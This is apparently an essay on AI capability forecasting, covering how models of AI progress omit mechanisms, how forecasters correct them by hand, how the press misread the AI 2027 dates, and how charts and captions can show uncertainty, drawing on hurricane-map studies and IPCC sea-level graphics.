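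A forecaster can learn even from a poor test by listing the developments the old model had no variable for. For example, a trend line drawn in 2023 had no term for companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably why horizons have grown faster since 2024.

The AI Futures Project's models have also left out mechanisms. The April 2025 model counted people as an input to software progress but not the compute they need for experiments. Until August 2026, its successor left out the time it takes to train a system with a new algorithm. Both omissions made progress look too fast. These two cases are some reason to expect that the next omission will do the same, though they don't prove it.

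### Measuring what a missing part is worth

When someone names a missing mechanism, forecasters can test its effect by adding it to the model and measuring how the forecast changes. The AI Futures Project did this when it rebuilt its model in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's accelerating version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031.

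The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The delay was a little over three years compared with the old model's steady version, which gave September 2028. This is why the change is usually described as three to five years.

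New measurements, which make up part of the first row, account for only about 0.6 years of the total. The second row is partly a missing mechanism, because the old model left out diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast, however hard new ideas became to find. The forecasters hadn't noticed they were assuming this. The third row is a change in what they expect, and only the fourth is purely a new part of the model.

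This history is a reason to doubt the original 80% intervals. Random draws can show how the date varies with a model's parameters, but not how it would change if the model had another part. In this case, a year of new data moved the date less than the forecasters' additions and repairs to the model did.

Adding a mechanism can also make later years emptier. For example, if a forecast is changed to include AI helping to build chip factories, milestones it had placed in the 2040s may move to the 2030s. The size of the change, in either direction, shows whether a mechanism matters. If the later years hardly change, the missing mechanism doesn't explain why they were empty.

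### How much agreement between models is worth

When several models have the same empty years, their agreement is strong evidence only if they don't share the assumption that leaves those years empty. METR's model and the December version of the AI Futures Model both give dates in the early 2030s, though for slightly different milestones. METR's model leaves out time horizons, research taste and accelerating trends, so the agreement suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on any of them.

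The AI Futures Model also slightly limits how far compute can make up for a shortage of people, while METR's model sets no such limit. Lifland thought it implausible that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that it might not be so implausible, and that the balance between compute and staff changes too little over the period for the choice to matter much.

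The agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model is much weaker evidence for the 2040s, because Kwa based his model on the other and both assume similar slow growth in compute after 2030, whatever AI discovers in the meantime. GATE is a better comparison for those years because its compute depends on how much money AI earns. If a blank period disappears when compute can respond to investment, the fixed compute schedule caused it.

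There are few other models to compare. Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential ones, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. They treat the move towards earlier dates as a strong signal because surveys, markets and models all show it. But they warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They recommend paying independent groups to stress-test the models and bringing in people from other fields, such as econometricians and historians of technology.

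### Is a flawed model worth using?

Titotal concluded from these problems that the *AI 2027* model had neither strong theoretical support nor a good match with data. Physicists normally want at least one of these before anyone acts on a model. Titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project accepted several of the technical points and paid titotal $500. The resulting fixes, together with corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the horizon-based model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

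The group rejected the advice to do without such models. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when AI will be able to do legal work, because the cost comes now and the benefit is spread over a career. Refusing to give a number often amounts to assuming that the date is far away. The group also said that "extreme uncertainty" can't guide decisions until someone specifies what it means. A forecaster who spreads AGI evenly over the next thousand years should plan very differently from one who gives some weight to what AI companies expect.

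*The practical value of flawed models*, another response to the critique, praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions much too confident. That seems fair. The critique shows that the original model's dates deserved little trust. This is a reason to publish the flaws with the dates and to expect large revisions, but not to trust an unstated guess more.

### Correcting for what the model leaves out

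Forecasters expect their models to be wrong and adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and he guessed that a more realistic assumption would give slightly later dates.

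Brendan Halstead made a similar correction in August 2026, when he cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also limited the time between that milestone and an AI at the level of top experts, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production, which would make very long gaps less likely. For each run, he drew the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, with equal probability.

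If a run reaches the Automated Coder in 2032 and expert-level AI in 2047, the corrected date for expert-level AI is equally likely to be 2034, 2037, 2042 or 2047. Across all runs, the cap halves the chance of a gap longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years to a quarter of what it was. Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months, in case some steps in research can't be sped up.

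One objection is that such numbers are arbitrary. If Halstead had drawn from five years, ten years, twenty years and no limit, the chance of a gap longer than five years would have fallen by a quarter instead of a half. Forecasters who share a model also disagree on which direction to adjust. Lifland moved his dates later, whereas in December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened the range on both sides.

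The exact sizes of the corrections are arbitrary, but leaving the model's result alone is also a choice, to correct by zero. People can also test the corrections. In April 2025 the later of the group's two models gave December 2028 for Lifland's superhuman coder, and his adjusted median was 2030. The revised models then gave still later dates, so his correction was in the same direction as the revisions. This is only mild support, because his own model isn't an independent check and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

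Past revisions also suggest how large a correction should be. Fixing one bug moved the forecast by nine months, all the fixes together moved it by 27 months, and rebuilding the model moved it by three to five years. Lifland's shift of about a year and a half is modest compared with the last two. A forecaster who trusted her model to within a few months would need to explain why the next revision should be so much smaller than these. The record covers only one team and one family of models, so it supports only a rough estimate.

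### When a wide tail covers a missing mechanism

These corrections make it harder to tell honest uncertainty from a missing mechanism. Lifland moved his 90th percentile from the model's 2062 to 2085, so he gave the years after 2062 more than the 10% they had in the model. Part of that probability is an honest allowance for things the model may lack that would delay the Automated Coder, though he can't describe all of them.

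The allowance covers only omissions that would change the date of a milestone already on the list. It adds no other events to the 2060s or 2070s. A wider range for the Automated Coder doesn't account for an unknown process that could cause a war or a new branch of science in those years. A forecaster who wants to allow for such events has to give them their own probability, even if she can only call them "something important that isn't on this list".

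If a forecaster publishes her curve before and after her corrections, readers can see how much of a wide tail is an allowance for missing mechanisms. That allowance should also change as the model improves. If someone adds the supply of training data to the AI Futures Model, Lifland should drop the part of his correction that accounted for it. Uncertainty about a parameter already in the model, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, would remain until somebody measured that parameter better.

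## How should an empty period be shown and described?

A forecaster may know exactly why the later years of a forecast are blank, but most readers see only the chart or a single date taken from it. They tend to assume that an event will certainly happen in the year the forecast gives, and that little will happen in the years left blank.

### How 2027 became a deadline

The AI Futures Project put 2027 in the title of its scenario, although it was never confident that superintelligence would arrive that year. When it published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that the destruction of humanity had been postponed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* explained in its first sentence that the delayed date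 was for AI that can code by itself, but its headline presented it as a date for extinction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the change as a reprieve.

The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January 2026, complaining that several articles had implied it was sure about 2027. Some articles had compared its old most likely year with a new median. It took some of the blame for that comparison because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

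The invented railway forecast shows how easily this mistake happens. Its most likely year is 2029 and its median is the end of 2031. If the forecaster gives the first date in one interview and the second in another, readers will think her forecast has moved by almost three years, although none of her probabilities has changed.

Readers can also miss labels. Some newspapers mistook Eli Lifland's dates for Daniel Kokotajlo's because they missed a note in the top left corner of the model's website. The AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default. It also wrote to every publication, but according to a comment on the forum copy of its post, only one replied, and that one denied that anything was wrong. By April the group had moved its dates earlier again, so the headlines about a delay were out of date within three months.

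In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord worries that when a named year passes quietly, people may dismiss whoever named it, along with their wider community. He expects some of this in 2027. The AI Futures Project has since put another year in a title, *AI 2040*, although it doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive then.

Ord also suggests a way to describe a broad forecast that is much harder to turn into a deadline. Kokotajlo's median at the time was four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as three to five. He prefers what a smart policymaker might say after hearing the whole distribution: it could be next year or six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside even that range.

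### What people see in hurricane maps

The closest experiments on this kind of misreading concern hurricane maps. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone to show where the centre of a storm may go, and the centre has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside it. The cone widens because forecasts get less accurate further ahead, and its width does not show the size of the storm.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, compared the cone with a set of sample tracks, each showing one path the storm might take. They showed 179 students in Utah one of the two displays, with an oil rig marked on the map, and asked how large or how strong the storm would be if it hit the rig. Each student answered 72 times, with different rigs, storms and starting values.

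Of those who saw the cone, 70% agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw tracks. Only 39% of the cone group understood that the forecasters were less certain about later positions. The track group did better, at 53%, but that difference was only just statistically significant, and nearly half of the group still missed the main point of the display.

The tracks caused a different mistake. Students judged the wind to be weaker at rigs further from the centre of the forecast, and their estimates fell about twice as fast with tracks as with the cone. They had been told to assume that the storm hit the rig, so the thinning of the lines should have made no difference. They seem to have mistaken a lower chance of a hit for a weaker storm. A reader who sees a few faint marks in the 2040s could likewise expect minor events instead of major ones with uncertain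 dates.

Single tracks also had too much influence. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. When a track ran through the rig nearer the centre, they chose that rig 99.7% of the time. When a track ran through the farther rig instead, they chose the nearer rig 64% of the time. The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so whether one touched a rig was very weak evidence of which rig would suffer more damage. Padilla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage", and got a similar result.

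Redesigning a forecast graphic doesn't necessarily help people interpret it. *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast Path* (Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) tested the official hurricane cone against two redesigns. One had blurred edges and a short explanation of how to read it. The other had three shades of grey, for chances of 33%, 50% and 67%, plus a longer explanation and separate maps for storm warnings. Forty-three students saw nine real storms in all three designs and divided 100 points among eight compass directions according to where they thought each storm would go. Neither redesign brought their answers closer to those of three experienced meteorologists.

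The experiments used small groups of students, and hardly any of those in Utah had lived through a hurricane. The cone also has a problem that AI charts don't, because width on a map normally means physical size. The experiments don't show which AI chart is best, but they are a good reason to test a chart on strangers before publishing it.

### One forecast, several drawings

| Form | What it shows well | What it hides |
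|---|---|---|
| Cumulative curve | The chance of arrival by any given year | The risk in a late year if the milestone hasn't happened yet |
| Probability per decade | How much of the forecast lies in later years | Timing within each decade |
| Fan chart | The range of a quantity in each year | The shape of individual runs |
| Sample of runs | How single futures unfold | Rare outcomes, and exact probabilities |
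| Marked last year of coverage | Where the forecast stops | Everything after that |
| Model's output beside the all-things-considered forecast | The size and direction of the forecaster's corrections | The reasons for them |

A cumulative curve needs a label at its right-hand end. For the railway forecast, the label would be "10% later or never", or "6% later, 4% never" if the forecaster has a view on the split. The line flattens in the later years, and a reader could easily mistake this for slower progress.

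Totals for each decade avoid that problem. The railway forecast gives 40% to the years up to 2030, 28% to 2031–2040, 11% to 2041–2050, 10% to 2051–2060, and 11% to later years or never. The 2040s and 2050s, which almost disappear in a chart of yearly bars, are easy to see in these totals. The periods should be about equally long, or the reader should be told that they aren't. Here the first period covers only four years, so its 40% is even more concentrated than it looks.

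Fan charts suit a quantity, such as the share of AI research that AI can do. The forecaster shades the range that contains, say, 80% of the runs in each year, with darker shading towards the middle. The shading can look like a smooth path that no run follows. If half the runs have reached 99% automation by 2038 and the other half are still near 60%, the middle of the fan is at about 80%, where there are no runs.

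A sample of runs would show the two groups, but it can miss unlikely outcomes. In a chart of 40 runs, like METR's, each line stands for 2.5% of the probability. An outcome with a 5% chance of happening has a 13% chance of appearing in none of the runs (0.95^40), and one with a 1% chance will be missing from about two-thirds of such charts. Readers may also give too much weight to any line that passes through the year they care about, as the students did with the tracks. Padilla and colleagues recommend sample tracks for judging overall patterns, but not for decisions about a single point. Someone who wants to know about 2045 is therefore probably better off with the decade totals.

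All these charts can make a milestone look sharper than it is. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from below but which thickens so gradually as they climb that they can't say when they entered it. An article in Nature argued in February 2026 that existing AI counts as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but agrees that the question is debatable. A forecaster who marks AGI on a sample run should draw a smudge a year or two wide instead of a dot.

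The modeller can mark the limit of a forecast by drawing a vertical line at the last year the model covers and hatching the area beyond it. *AI 2027* does something similar in prose, with a box between the chapters on late 2026 and January 2027 about why its authors are much less certain from there on. A single line is enough if every run stops in the same year. If runs stop at different times, the modeller can print below the axis what share of them is still going. A reader who sees "10% of runs" under 2045 will understand that the remaining lines don't represent the whole forecast.

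Showing a model's output beside the forecaster's own view is most useful when the forecaster's adjustments go in different directions. Lifland moved the model's date for the Automated Coder later, but in January 2026 his median for AI at the level of top experts was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, according to the AI Futures Project. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he had also raised the model's 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder to 60%. A reader given only the adjusted figures couldn't see how much of the forecast came from outside the model.

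### A dashed line for ice sheets

Climate scientists have had to graph a process they know about but can't predict well. Parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse much faster than most models project, for example if tall ice cliffs start to break under their own weight. Researchers disagree about whether and when this would happen.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dealt with this in its 2021 report by keeping these processes out of its main range. If emissions are very high, the report's likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Above that range, the chart has a separate dashed line for projections that include the poorly understood ice-sheet processes. The IPCC says it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, and labels those figures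 "low confidence".

Stretching the likely range to 2 metres would have implied that the IPCC knew roughly how probable a collapse was, but if it had left the process out, many readers would have taken 1.01 metres as close to the maximum. The dashed line marks the 83rd percentile of the projections that include these processes, so about a sixth of those projections are higher.

An AI forecaster could do the same with the effect of AI on chip production. She would shade the range from her main model, then add a dashed line from a version in which AI helps to design chips and pay for factories. She would label the line to show that she has little confidence in the size of the effect. She can calculate this line because she can roughly model the process, which she couldn't do for a method nobody has invented.

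### Should a forecaster add placeholder events?

One way to allow for unknown inventions is to put a marker such as "a major new method, date unknown" somewhere in the 2040s. The argument for this is that leaving the period blank unintentionally implies that AI research will produce nothing important for twenty years, which most forecasters don't believe.

A placeholder on a time axis has to sit at a particular date, and the hurricane experiments suggest that readers would give a single mark far too much weight if it fell near a year they cared about. A placeholder also implies a number of events. If fundamental advances have a 10% chance of happening each year, a ten-year period has only a 39% chance of containing exactly one, so a chart with one marker per decade would show the wrong number most of the time. Readers would also have to guess whether the new method speeds up the milestones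 already on the chart, replaces them or has no effect on them.

A rate is better when there are past cases to count. The forecaster can run a pale band across all the later years with the label "fundamental advances: about one per decade so far, dates unknown". This shows readers roughly how many advances to expect without favouring any year. The rate is still uncertain because it depends on a handful of cases and on someone's opinion of what counts as fundamental. If AI takes over most research, the old rate may no longer be a useful guide.

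When there are no past cases to count, a labelled gap is more honest than an estimate. Nobody has a record of what societies do in the ten years after superintelligence arrives, so any rate for those years would be invented. "Not forecast" is the right label, perhaps with a few examples of what the forecaster left out.

Placeholders do less harm in written scenarios, where a story needs events and the author can explain that an event is only an example. The intelligence explosion in *AI 2040* is in effect such a placeholder.

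### The five milestones, redrawn

The forecaster with five unrelated milestones had a timeline that was blank up to 2060, even though she expected about two of them by then. Suppose she spreads the probability of each milestone like this:

| | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2050 | 2051–2060 | After 2060 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each milestone | 3% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| Expected number, out of five | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |

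In the new drawing, each milestone has its own row, starting with the robot that can rewire an old house. A coloured strip covers 2027 to 2060, darker in the decades with more probability and marked with the percentages. The strip is palest at the left and darkest from 2041 on, so the years that looked emptiest now have the most colour. Each row ends with two boxes, "after 2060: 40%" and "never: 15%". Large type under the rows gives the expected number of milestones in each decade.

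Below that are twenty thin horizontal lines. Each line is a simulated future, with a dot wherever a milestone happens. About one line has no dots before 2060, eleven have one or two, and eight have three or more. Readers can see that the forecaster expects events but doesn't know which ones or when. If all five milestones depended on the same breakthrough, the coloured strips would stay the same, but the dots would bunch together on about nine lines and the other eleven would be empty.

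A hatched strip along the bottom has the label "events not on this list: not forecast".

### Captions for blank years

A caption should give the reason for the blank and a number readers can check. It should be inside the blank area, because people copy charts without the surrounding text. The explanations that Millet and colleagues added didn't help their students, so a forecaster should test her caption by asking a few people who are new to the chart, "What does this forecaster expect in the 2040s?" If they answer "not much" and that isn't what she expects, she needs to rewrite the caption.

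Vague words also cause trouble. A commenter on the AI Futures Project correction suggested a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase has an agreed range of probabilities, as "likely" does in IPCC reports. A caption usually has room to give the probability itself instead.

For the five milestones, where the dates are uncertain, the caption could be:

> We expect about two of these five milestones by 2060, but we can't say which or when. Something could still happen in a year without a marker.

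An expected slowdown is a prediction, so its caption should include a sign that it was wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for policymakers, who should decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. They suggest, for example, that if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. A forecaster who accepts the figures from 80,000 Hours on computing power could write:

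> We expect fewer new capabilities after 2030, because we think computing power for AI will grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. If it is still growing threefold a year in 2033, these milestones should move earlier.

If the model simply doesn't cover the later years, the caption should make clear that the forecaster isn't predicting anything about them:

> Our model stops at superintelligence or in 2045, whichever comes first. We make no forecast for the hatched years. For the years it covers, the model leaves out wars, new laws and any effect of AI on chip production.

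Many charts need a mixture. For the right-hand side of METR's chart of 40 runs, the caption could be:

> Each line ends at 99.9999% automation because we stop the calculation there, although progress would continue. The lines that extend furthest into the future are mostly the slowest runs. We also assume that computing power grows more slowly after 2029, which delays automation in every run that hasn't finished by then.
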